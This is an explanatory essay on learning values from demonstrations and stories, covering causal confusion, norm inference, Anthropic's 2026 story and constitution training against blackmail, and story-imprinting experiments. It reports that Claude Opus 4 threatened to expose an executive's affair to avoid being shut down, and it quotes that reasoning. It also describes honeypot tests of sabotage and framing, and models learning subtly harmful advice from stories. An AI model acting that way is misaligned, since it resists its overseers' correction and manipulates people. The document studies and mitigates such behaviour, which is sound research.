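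If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, though we would still have to be sure that a variable labelled "Bob's behaviour" held information about Bob's behaviour. With a human Alice, we would have to find the equivalent variables in her brain. In practice, a friend would watch what she did when she already knew Bob's hand, but would rely on many assumptions about Alice without noticing them.

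Where people look is a more practical source of evidence. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of human gaze to train agents that learn by imitation. Gaze is a promising source of tacit knowledge because people look at what they need for a task even if they couldn't list it. The method aims to address the risk that a program may learn to respond to the wrong thing, which is a different problem from Alice's.

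### The bowl beside the cup

So far, the designer of the park example has told the program to count steps and trampled flowers. A program that works from camera images has to learn what matters. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to make coffee, and the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. It will then grasp the cup every time during training but miss when somebody moves the bowl. Similarly, if every flower bed in the recordings has a fence, an imitator might learn to avoid fences and then trample a bed without one.

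*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) identified this as a basic problem of imitation. The learner sees everything the expert sees but does not know which of those things caused the expert's actions. This is separate from compounding error, because the learner may have the wrong rule even if it never makes a slip.

To remedy this confusion, De Haan and colleagues first separate what the learner sees into factors, such as the fence and the flowers. They then train a policy for the different possible sets of causes. Two factors give four possible sets, and 20 factors give more than a million, so training covers many sets at once. Finally, the learner acts in the environment, in situations chosen to show which set is right. At an unfenced flower bed, for example, a policy that responds to fences and one that responds to flowers will act differently. De Haan and colleagues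 saw the confusion arise in natural settings but tested their remedy only in simpler artificial ones.

Sometimes the misleading cue is the expert's own previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. Suppose a driver changes pedal every five seconds and the computer records ten moments a second. A policy that always repeats the last action will be right 98% of the time, but if the car starts at rest, it will never move. Because the misleading cue is known in advance, the paper's remedy can be simpler, using only recordings and no practice.

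*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting situation of each attempt and uses the results to hide misleading information from the learner. The method doesn't need to ask the expert more questions or know the expert's reward. In two small simulations, it did nearly as well as a policy from which the researchers had removed the misleading information by hand.

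Programs that learn a reward can be confused in the same way. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which the program learned a reward from people's preferences between pairs of attempts. It could learn the wrong reward even after many comparisons. When people tried to make their demonstrations instructive, the program learned from fewer examples, but every way of collecting preferences left some confusion. A preference for walking round the fenced bed rather than across it doesn't show whether the flowers or the fence made the difference.

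### Rules instead of rewards

Even a correct reward might be the wrong kind of thing to learn. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) respond to Russell's proposal in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, arguing that inferring a reward from behaviour isn't enough to make a machine act ethically.

Part of their objection is that inverse reinforcement learning may learn from people who behave badly. They describe a shop where an agent can buy a trinket for $30 that it values at $60, or steal the trinket and risk a penalty of 100 if caught. Ignoring a small time penalty, buying is worth 30 points and stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught. If that chance is 10%, stealing is worth 50, so the agent steals, and a program that infers a reward from watching it will learn to steal too. Any method that learns from examples has this problem, whether it learns rewards or rules.

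Their deeper objection is that people judge conduct by things that behaviour doesn't show, including intentions, reasons and what the person would have done in other circumstances. If the chance of being caught in the shop is 50%, stealing is worth only 10, and the would-be thief pays like everyone else. An honest customer differs only in what they would do if nobody was watching. The same norm can also call for actions that look quite different. Someone who finds a person in pain might run to call a nurse or stay and hold their hand, and either would follow the norm of looking after people in pain.

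Arnold and colleagues also want a machine to be able to explain its behavior. A robot that has learned to stand in a queue should be able to say that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how queues work, and people should be able to correct the rule if it is wrong. They therefore propose that machines represent legal, ethical and moral principles explicitly and use them to make decisions. Ryle would object that a machine with the right principles might still apply them stupidly, but Arnold and colleagues don't want to rely on rules alone. Their later work combines explicit rules with learning from examples.

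### A robot that needs to remember consent

In Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, the same researchers tested IRL on a robot that looks after a sick person. The robot should provide care only if the person wants it. The person signals from time to time that they consent or that they withdraw consent, and says nothing otherwise, so the robot has to act on the last signal. Half of the rule, in a notation called temporal logic, is

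G(consent given → ((X care given) U consent withdrawn))

G means "always", X means "at the next moment" and U means "until". So whenever the person consents, the robot must give care from the next moment until they withdraw consent. The other half forbids care from the moment the person withdraws consent until they give it again.

Kasenberg and colleagues gave the IRL program 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, all of which followed the rule. In each of 500 trials, the robot it trained did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of the steps, either caring without consent or neglecting someone who wanted care. They explain that a reward can depend only on the present state, which does not include the last signal.

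This explanation isn't quite right, because the state includes whether the robot gave care a moment ago. A robot could follow the rule perfectly with no other memory by obeying each signal and otherwise continuing what it was doing. The experiment failed because its reward could depend on the state but not on the robot's action in that state, and the robot's actions had no effect on the person's signals. Under these conditions, if giving care is the better choice in one state, it is the better choice in every state. The trained robot would therefore always give care or never give it, and would be wrong about half the time, which matches the results. A reward for the right action in each state would have worked.

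The general point still holds if the robot also has to fetch water. Its last action would then no longer show whether the person had consented, so it would need a separate memory of the last signal. A designer could add that memory to the state, much as Quixote added the story so far. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers don't know in advance which facts about the past a norm will depend on, and that anyone who did would nearly know the norm already. Storing the whole past doesn't help either, because the robot would never be in the same state twice.

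They prefer *norm inference*, in which a program searches for a rule in temporal logic that explains the behaviour. The program turns each candidate rule into a small machine that tracks exactly what the rule requires. It favours short rules that the person breaks much less often than someone acting at random would. In the park, "never step on the flowers" is a good candidate because the person breaks it on 1 walk in 10, while a random walker would break it on 5 in 10. "Never fly over the flowers" doesn't help explain the person's behaviour, because a random walker would always obey it too.

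People can read and dispute the resulting sentence, which is an advantage over a list of weights. But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to norm inference, because the method assumes that the person is trying to follow the rule. Someone trying hard to break the rule "always step on the flowers" would behave the same way. The inferred rule also doesn't specify how much the flowers matter, so it can't be used to decide whether saving 10 steps would justify trampling them. And the designer still has to supply the basic terms, such as "flowers" and "consent", as Kasenberg and colleagues admit.

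A person's principles can also conflict. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018) warns that IRL will then settle on a single reward, which may be a compromise that hides the conflict. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, keep rewards but adjust the balance between them by asking for people's preferences during training. They tested this on simulated delivery and emergency tasks with conflicting norms. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already shown that an agent in a small search-and-rescue world could learn norms from demonstrations and still do its task as well as possible. In 2025 Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, in *HAVA*, proposed a hybrid method that uses norms to weigh the rewards an agent receives.

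Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that a machine has to learn what a norm is for, which takes common-sense reasoning as well as data. Someone who runs across a flower bed to pull a child out of a pond breaks the rule against stepping on the flowers, but nobody who understood the rule would object.

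## Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI

A story can explain what a rule is for, because its narrator can say why a character followed it. In May 2026 Anthropic described training its Claude language models on stories about AI systems that behave well for good reasons. Models trained this way were less likely to use blackmail in tests.

### How a chat model is made

Companies train chat models in three stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The resulting *base model* can continue almost any text in the same style, whether a recipe or a villain's speech. In *fine-tuning*, the model trains on sample conversations and learns to write the replies of one character, the Assistant. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good replies. In one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a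 second model learns from their choices how to score new ones. The later stages make the Assistant the model's usual character, but the model can still write all the others.

### The executive's affair

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI systems in fictional dilemmas. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known one. An AI system monitoring the email of a made-up company, Summit Bridge, learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, up to 96% of the time according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

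Other tests gave the AI a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Researchers call such a test a *honeypot* because it offers a tempting way to misbehave. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints an account in which Anthropic reported some harmful behaviour in models from every major provider it tested, not only Claude. At that time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside the tests.

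### Where the blackmail came from

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer and more technical version of Anthropic's report. The rewards in Claude's safety training might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. Training for other purposes, such as programming, might have had bad side effects. Or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

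Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehavior was largely due to a gap in training coverage. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations with a user, but in the tests the model read email and took actions by itself. They suggest that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In a lot of science fiction, an AI facing shutdown resists.

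Anthropic gives two kinds of evidence. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high for Claude. Safety training had so far tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character. Anthropic also ran a smaller version of its safety training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour decreased slightly and soon levelled off, which suggests that this training neither caused the problem nor did much to fix it.

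This is reasonable evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining, but weaker evidence that science fiction was responsible, since pretraining text also contains thrillers, accounts of office feuds and articles about the dangers of AI. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, which is more cautious than The Next Web's headline.

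### Good conduct, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios like the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They collected a model's responses and used another model to discard those in which the AI misbehaved, which left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens. After training on them, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 15% of test runs, down from 22%.

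The small effect surprised the researchers, because every transcript showed the AI refusing a temptation much like those in the tests. The filter may partly explain this. If the model misbehaves 95% of the time in one scenario and 5% in another, the first will yield a usable transcript one time in 20 and the second 19 times in 20. The model will therefore train mostly on situations it already handled well, as happens when developers drop unsolved maths problems from training.

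The researchers then produced the responses with an extra paragraph in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation. The most effective paragraph told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception, argue loudly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the paragraph before training, so the model learned to respond that way without it. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

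Two of the transcripts show the difference. Without the extra paragraph, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats considers sabotaging a rival system. It refuses, but most of its answer is about the safety of the boats, and only one sentence explains why sabotage would be wrong. With the paragraph, another AI could alter performance data. It explains that doing so would falsify records, agrees that the measure is unfair, and decides to object through the proper channels.

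Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples with admirable reasoning teach more than examples of good behaviour alone. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the extra paragraph also changed the AI's behaviour from merely declining to objecting openly.

The most efficient training text looked much less like the tests. The researchers had Claude write conversations in which a *user* faces the dilemma and asks for advice. In one, a power grid's head of cybersecurity wants to let software cut off more of the network without human approval, because attacks are getting faster. Claude declines to name a new limit, asks why an automatic response once cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse.

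| Training text for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful choices in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning | about 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set with more reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As a last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

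Of the models the researchers compared, the one trained on advice also misbehaved least on a broader automated assessment. Training on examples that closely resemble the tests has worked less well outside those tests. Anthropic used this method for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider the method risky because it can stop the misbehavior that a test detects without removing its cause.

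Training a model to give advice changed how it acted, which Ryle might not have expected, since he separated good conduct from skill at giving moral advice. One explanation is that the model's advice and actions are both text from the same network. The tests also required little skill, since the model could already send an email and only had to choose which one to send.

### What a transcript leaves out

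An AI that leaves a rival's files alone may be honest or only afraid of being caught, like the paying customer in Arnold and colleagues' shop example. A model trained on a transcript that shows only the action could learn either motive.

Adding the reason removes much of this ambiguity. The reason in "I left the files alone because changing them would deceive the people who rely on the comparison" also applies to forged reports and misleading summaries, which aren't in the example. A model trained on this sentence learns to predict the words of the reason as well as the action, and may produce similar reasons before it acts in a new case.

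But the reason has to be a good one, since Claude's explanations for blackmail already mentioned ethics. In one, it conceded that using the affair was "an ethical gray area" but went ahead because a shutdown would stop the AI from pursuing its goal. After training on the advice conversations, the model considered five options in the same situation. It rejected blackmail as manipulative, noted that the company's leaders had approved the shutdown, and decided to comply. Both answers weigh ethics against the goal, but the second gives ethics more weight.

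In a conversation, the assistant's reasons usually appear only in what it tells the user. In a story, the narrator can also describe what a character noticed, wanted, felt and decided against, which is partly why Kutasov and colleagues chose stories. Storytelling also suits tacit knowledge because the narrator can put into words a judgement that the character makes without stating it.

### Writing stories from a constitution

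Anthropic's training text starts from its constitution, published in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) prefer good judgement to strict rules in most cases, and try to explain the rules they do impose. They argue that even narrow training can change a model's general picture of its character. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this was no use to the person asking, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. They also tell Claude that it is "not the robotic AI of science fiction" and need not think of itself in terms of earlier ideas about AI.

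Telling a model this can change its expectations, and Anthropic also changes them by giving it different fiction. In their first experiment, the researchers gave a base model the constitution, a statement that Claude had written stories about superintelligent AI in keeping with the constitution, and a title. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it wrote the story. The researchers produced 14 million tokens of these stories, none of them aimed at blackmail or the other tests.

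Anthropic trained a base model on the stories, and then on ordinary sample conversations so it could act as a chat model. It misbehaved significantly less in the tests than a model not trained on the stories. Anthropic calls this method *synthetic document fine-tuning*. It is a form of midtraining, which *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines as training a base model on documents about facts, rules or motives that should influence its later behaviour.

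The researchers went on to produce a much larger and more varied collection. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the document, Claude itself uses the constitution to write many kinds of training data. Kutasov and colleagues describe the procedure for one set:

1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It divides each type into narrower ones, such as a French podcast that is sceptical about AI, which gives several thousand.
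3. It drafts documents of each narrower type.
4. A fresh copy of Claude reviews and rewrites each draft.
5. Claude scores the results, and the researchers keep those most consistent with the constitution.

The instructions allow documents to criticise the constitution, because real documents would, but not to show Claude breaking it. They also forbid common names such as Chen and Smith, which the model would otherwise overuse.

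Kutasov and colleagues also turned the same documents into questions and answers and trained separate models on them. These models learned the constitution's contents less well than the models trained on the original documents. The researchers suspect that models learn facts mainly from documents and learn how to use those facts from conversations. A model trained on answers about unfamiliar facts might conclude that the Assistant makes things up.

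The researchers then wrote about 12,000 more stories, some 30 million tokens, which narrate the characters' inner lives. The characters set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, many of them with users. Adding these stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers wanted to give the Assistant the habits of a psychologically healthy person, but they admit that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well. They did not report a comparison with the same stories without the narration of inner lives, which would show how much that narration contributed. That comparison would not show whether a model would learn the same habits from stories about human characters.

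Training on a large set of documents with an emphasis on stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The advice conversations reduced the average rate over three tests from 22% to about 1%, but the two results are hard to compare because the experiments also had different starting points. The advice conversations were used to train Claude Sonnet 4, which had already had Anthropic's full safety training, while the documents were used to train base models that afterwards received only ordinary conversations.

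A model might also memorise the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled more of its contents gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. This suggests the models learned more than the wording. But models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. They had learned about a well-behaved character called Claude but did not fully identify with it.

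### After reinforcement learning

The documents come early in training, so later training could erase what they teach, as practice erased the *Minecraft* agent's unused skills. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small model. They trained one on ordinary sample conversations and problems. They trained the other three on the constitutional documents, then gave one ordinary examples, one examples of harmless behaviour, and one conversations about the model's values. Finally, they trained all four with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

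The versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead throughout, both misbehaving less and acting admirably more often. But the rewards in this experiment encouraged the same conduct as the documents. Much of a commercial model's reinforcement learning rewards other things, such as solving programming problems, and the experiment doesn't show whether the lessons would last through that kind of training. When Baines and colleagues tested midtraining independently, they found that conflicting examples in later training could undo its effects.

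Anthropic also improved the reinforcement learning itself by adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to existing exercises in which a user makes a harmful request. The model never needed the tools, and the requests stayed the same, but its behaviour in the tests improved somewhat faster. This fits the explanation that safety training had covered too few kinds of situation, because the model had rarely seen harmful requests and tools together.

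### Small models with different reading

Anthropic could not easily pretrain Claude again without the science fiction, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on smaller models in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only what the text contained about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most documents that mentioned AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

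The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers wrote thousands of synthetic documents for each question based on an article or podcast, but none for the others, to see whether the lessons carried over to the textbook questions.

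| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, textbook questions | Bad choices on matching questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The later training consisted of fine-tuning and a stage in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. For the last column, the researchers also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

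The table partly supports Anthropic's explanation. Reading about AI made the models choose worse, but reading about good AI made them choose much better. Adding good examples also worked better than removing almost all text about AI. The good documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and explains why it rejects it, and the model that read almost nothing about AI had never seen anyone think such a choice through. The idea also supports the approach of *Goofus and Gallant*, which shows children the wrong choice as well as the right one.

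One row is puzzling because, after the later training, the model that had read extra documents about bad AI did better than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned to represent bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of that behaviour. But when they added the bad documents only near the end of pretraining, the model stayed worse, choosing the bad action about 42% of the time.

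The good documents also worked when the researchers added them late. One model read 500 million tokens of them during the last 1% of its pretraining. With the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it ended up choosing the bad action 9% of the time, the same rate as the model that had read them throughout. A developer could therefore add such documents to a finished base model, as Anthropic did. The documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. They did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of unsafe example makes a model behave badly in general.

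Tice and colleagues also tested two sets of general stories, and both did far worse than the documents about the tested situations. One set put helpful AI characters into classic fiction, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character who embodied principles from a constitution and had a special symbol for a name. These stories did help when the researchers told the model that it was that character, so the model seems to have associated the good behavior with the name.

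This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's. Tice and colleagues point out that their successful documents closely resemble the test, whereas much of a story is plot and scenery. They also suspect that a model this small cannot apply a lesson from a story set on a Mississippi raft to a question about deceiving its developers. Anthropic's models are much more capable, and its early stories were about superintelligent AI, which is closer to the tests than a story about a companion for Huck Finn. Nobody has yet tried both kinds of text on the same model with the same test, which would be the simplest way to resolve the difference.

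Tice and colleagues tested their models with two-option questions, and choosing the right letter is easier than behaving well over a long task. Anthropic's tests let the model act, but they depend on a few invented scenarios.

### A perfect score

Anthropic reports that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. The stories can't account for all of this. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and it changed much else in its training around the same time. Later models' training data may also have included discussion of the test, which Anthropic published in 2025 and newspapers covered widely. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because both finished pretraining before then.

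Anthropic ran all the experiments on its own models with its own training methods, mostly using small and medium-sized versions of Claude. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may not get the same results, and ask them to try. They cannot fully explain why documents work better than conversations, and they do not know why reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the constitution but not their answers to open questions about values. They also cannot rule out situations in which Claude would still do serious harm.

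Anthropic's researchers do not present the stories as a substitute for sound rewards. They do not believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environment rewarded cheating.

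## Story imprinting: which characters a language model copies

Anthropic's stories were about AI systems. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), Jorio Cocola, Lev McKinney, Harry Mayne and their colleagues instead fine-tuned chat models on short stories with only human characters. Afterwards, the models behaved like some of those characters in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories, an effect the researchers call *story imprinting*. The Assistant picked up habits and opinions, including a distaste for spreadsheets, and it picked up more from characters who resembled it.

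### Dialogue first, narration second

The stories are 500 to 1,000 words long on average, have hardly any plot, and mostly show one person asking another for help. A language model first writes the dialogue, in which one character has an odd habit. In a simplified example, John asks Alex to comment on a draft without editing it. Alex agrees, then remarks that bees communicate through waggle dances. The model then adds narration without changing what the characters say. Because the steps are separate, the researchers can produce several narrations of the same conversation.

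Each story becomes a training example in which a user asks for a story about John and Alex and the Assistant writes it. The user never mentions the character's habit of talking about bees. During training, the Assistant therefore writes about a character with this habit, but never talks about bees to a user itself.

To test the trained model, the researchers have another model play a user who wants advice on something outside the stories, such as feeding a puppy or planning a barbecue. The two talk for several turns, and a third model scores the transcript for signs of the habit. The researchers chose silly habits, such as bringing up bees, because chat models don't normally do these things unprompted, so a model that does probably learned the habit from the stories.

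### A pause over the keyboard

In one experiment, the characters never mention the trait. GPT-5.4-mini wrote conversations in which a helper either assists someone with a spreadsheet, such as a catalogue of 312 paperbacks, or comforts someone, for example after the death of a dog. The helper always gives good advice, and neither character expresses a preference about the task.

A second model, Kimi-K2, then wrote the narration, with instructions to suggest through body language that the helper liked or disliked the task, without saying so. In one story, Marco asks Mai to help him merge two spreadsheets, and her fingertips settle on the keys "like a pianist recognizing the home-row keys". In another, Shan asks Reese about a spreadsheet formula, and Reese's fingers stop mid-keystroke. Reese then says "Absolutely" and explains what to do.

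Some narrations revealed the preference, so two more models checked every story. The researchers discarded a story if either model flagged a passage that named the helper's attitude. For example, they rejected a story containing "as if mapping something she preferred not to touch" but kept one in which a character's grip tightens on a pen.

This left three sets of 4,000 stories. In one set, the helpers seem to like spreadsheets and dislike emotional support. In another, the preferences are reversed, and in the third, the narration is neutral. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 four times on each set. They asked each trained model which of two tasks it would prefer, pairing each of 20 spreadsheet tasks with each of 20 emotional support tasks in both orders, for 800 questions. They also tried pairs of related tasks that the stories didn't include.

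| Task chosen | No training on stories | Neutral stories | Helpers like spreadsheets | Helpers dislike spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets over emotional support | 36% | 43% | 66% | 16% |
| Logic puzzles over comforting books and films | 38% | 36% | 61% | 32% |

Training on any stories can change a model's answers, so the right baseline is a model trained on neutral stories. Compared with that baseline, a liking for spreadsheets in the stories raised the choice of spreadsheet work by 23 percentage points, and a dislike lowered it by 27. The liking also raised the choice of logic puzzles by 25 points, but the dislike lowered it by only 4. In two related comparisons, the model trained on the liking chose investment tasks over gifts and celebrations more often than the model trained on the dislike (50% vs. 37%), and strategy games over heartfelt writing more often (41% vs. 24%).

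The researchers repeated the experiment with Latin and botany. Kimi-K2.6 chose Latin 36% of the time before training, 81% after stories whose helpers seemed to enjoy it, and 22% after stories whose helpers seemed not to. GPT-4.1's results were less clear. It chose spreadsheets 24% of the time before training, 67% after the stories about liking them, and 19% after the stories about disliking them. The neutral stories also moved it well away from spreadsheets, so the stories about disliking them may have added little. The researchers did not investigate why the neutral stories had this effect.

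This is good evidence that a model can learn something from a story without the story stating it. The conversations come from the same pool whether the helper seems keen or reluctant, so the difference must come from the narration. However, every set paired a liking for one task with a dislike of the other, so the model may have learned to avoid comforting people rather than to like spreadsheets. The test also measured only what the model said it would choose, not how well it did spreadsheet work.

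The preference also wasn't tacit in Polanyi's sense, because the researchers knew what it was and explicitly told Kimi-K2 to imply it. Their experiment tests whether a model can infer what a storyteller leaves unsaid, but not whether it can learn something the storyteller is unable to say.

### A harmful habit

The researchers also tested a habit that developers would not want. In some stories, a helpful character starts giving subtly bad advice when the other person behaves in a certain way. After training on a set in which fewer than 2% of the stories had such a character, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user behaved that way, and in none where the user didn't. When trained only on harmless stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations where the user behaved that way.

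Some of that 16% may not be imitation, because chat models sometimes abandon good advice when a user seems unhappy with it. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test in which the cue had nothing to do with the advice. The GPT-4.1 model trained on the fewest bad stories gave almost no harmful advice in this test, but the one trained on many more still gave harmful advice. Kimi-K2.6 picked up the habit from the small number of stories even in the stricter test, though the result is less clear because its control model also gave some unsafe answers. Whether so few stories are enough to teach the habit seems to depend on the model and the test.

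### Bees from the helpful, crows from the dismissive

To find out which characters a language model copies, the researchers trained models on 8,000 stories. Half the stories had a friendly, competent helper, and half had a different character, such as a dismissive person who wanted to get out of the conversation. When told not to do something, one kind of character started mentioning bees and the other started mentioning crows. Only half of each kind's stories included such an instruction. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case bees were easier to learn than crows.

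Suppose a user asks the trained model for a barbecue menu and insists that it include no hot dogs. If the model plans the menu and adds a fact about bees, it has copied the character who talked about bees. The researchers ran about 1,000 conversations for each pair of characters and counted how often the model mentioned each animal.

The Assistant copied the helpful character in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive one in about 10%. The gap was smallest when the other character was equally polite but was the one asking for help. In that case, the Assistant copied the helper about 30% of the time and the help-seeker about 20%. The researchers call the Assistant's tendency to take on more of the behaviour of characters like itself the *affinity effect*. The effect also appeared with sarcastic characters and saboteurs, and when the habit was talking like a pirate or like Shakespeare.

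The model had also learned the dismissive character's habit. When the researchers told it to be dismissive, it switched to that character's animal. In another experiment, the unusual character was sarcastic, wrote numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. The researchers told the model to adopt these features one after another, and the more it adopted, the more often it produced that character's animal and the less often the ordinary helper's.

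The effect doesn't depend on the long training that produces the Assistant. The researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, directly on the stories and then gave it sample dialogues to continue. When the dialogues featured a helpful AI, the model favoured the helpful characters' habits. When they featured Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television, it favoured the habits of the sarcastic and dismissive characters. When continuing Fred's dialogues, it also copied the ordinary helper more than it copied a polite help-seeker, who was even less like Fred.

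### A Yale sweatshirt

The Assistant is obviously helpful and polite. The researchers also used the affinity effect to look for a less obvious resemblance, by giving the helpers university affiliations.

A model wrote the stories with a blank wherever the helper's university would be named, for instance on a mug or a sweatshirt. The names were filled in last so that the model couldn't match other details to the university, for example by giving the Yale helper a bigger kitchen. Half the helpers got elite universities such as Yale, Cambridge and MIT, and half got universities such as Wichita State and the University of Northern Iowa. When the other character said they were confused, one group of helpers began mentioning otters and the other group octopuses. GPT-4.1 copied the elite helpers' animal in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' animal in 21.7%.

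In six further comparisons using GPT-4.1, with different animals and amounts of narration, the elite helpers always had more influence, but their lead ranged from 3 to 28 points. Kimi-K2.6 copied the elite helpers 44.7% of the time and the others 13.0%. That lead nearly vanished (26.5% against 23.3%) when the researchers made each training step change the model more. The effect seems real, but its size is very uncertain.

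University names also affected the model's opinions. In another set of stories, one character argues that the priority should be either protecting future generations or helping people alive today. The researchers changed only which speakers were linked to elite universities, then had GPT-4.1 answer 16 questions about moral priorities and choose between invented charities in 24 pairs.

| Stories | Answers favouring the future | Choice of the future-focused charity |
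|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite speakers favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite speakers favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The model moved towards the elite speakers' views on both the questions and the charities. On the questions, nearly all the movement came when elite speakers favoured the future, and on the charities, when they favoured the present. Reading the debates at all affected the choice of charity more than the speakers' universities did. It raised how often the model chose the future-focused charity from 16.3% to 69.2%, even though the stories argued both sides equally.

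The researchers suggest that the Assistant may resemble a graduate of an elite university because it is an expert on many subjects, or because representing it as one helped during training. They also note that ChatGPT, asked where it would have gone to university, often answers MIT. They doubt that the model is deferring to prestige, because an earlier study found that a source's credibility had little effect on whether a model came to believe its claims, though that study did not set rival sources against each other. Riedl hoped that an agent could learn a culture's values from its stories, but a model influenced more by Yale than by Wichita State would learn them unevenly.

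### More than matching words

The researchers give several reasons to think the models learned more than which words follow which. Learning only that could look like copying a character, because if "crow" always appears soon after "don't" in the stories, a model might repeat the pattern in a chat.

Every story used different wording for the characters' bad advice and the behaviour that triggered it, and the test conversations were about different subjects. Mai and Reese never said which tasks they preferred, so the model had no sentence to copy when it stated a preference. In the stories, the cue never came in the opening message, but the trained model also responded to it there, though less often. Word matching alone would not explain why the model favoured the friendly helper's animal over the dismissive one's.

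The last argument is weaker than it looks, because a friendly helper in a story and a chat model answering a question use many of the same phrases, so a model that matched tone and vocabulary would also favour the friendly helper. The university experiment is better evidence against the sceptic's view, because the two sets of stories differ only in the names, and the test conversations don't mention universities.

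The researchers' own account is still a kind of pattern matching, but on the model's internal state instead of its words. In the stories, an internal state like "a helpful character has just been told not to do something" comes before a remark about bees. If the model is in a similar state during a chat, it will make the same remark. The researchers don't say how to measure this similarity. For helpfulness this hardly matters, since the Assistant is clearly helpful. For universities, the only evidence that the states are similar is the copying itself, which the similarity is supposed to explain.

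### Small stories and a large library

Each story repeats a university's name about five times, which the researchers admit is very unnatural. They could swap one name for another but could not swap dispositions the same way, so the sarcastic and helpful characters may differ in ways that nobody intended.

In most of the experiments, the Assistant is also the author of the stories, which might make it more likely to share the characters' habits. Tests on the base model, which had no Assistant, suggest that the affinity effect doesn't depend on that authorship. The researchers did not report a similar check for the implied preferences.

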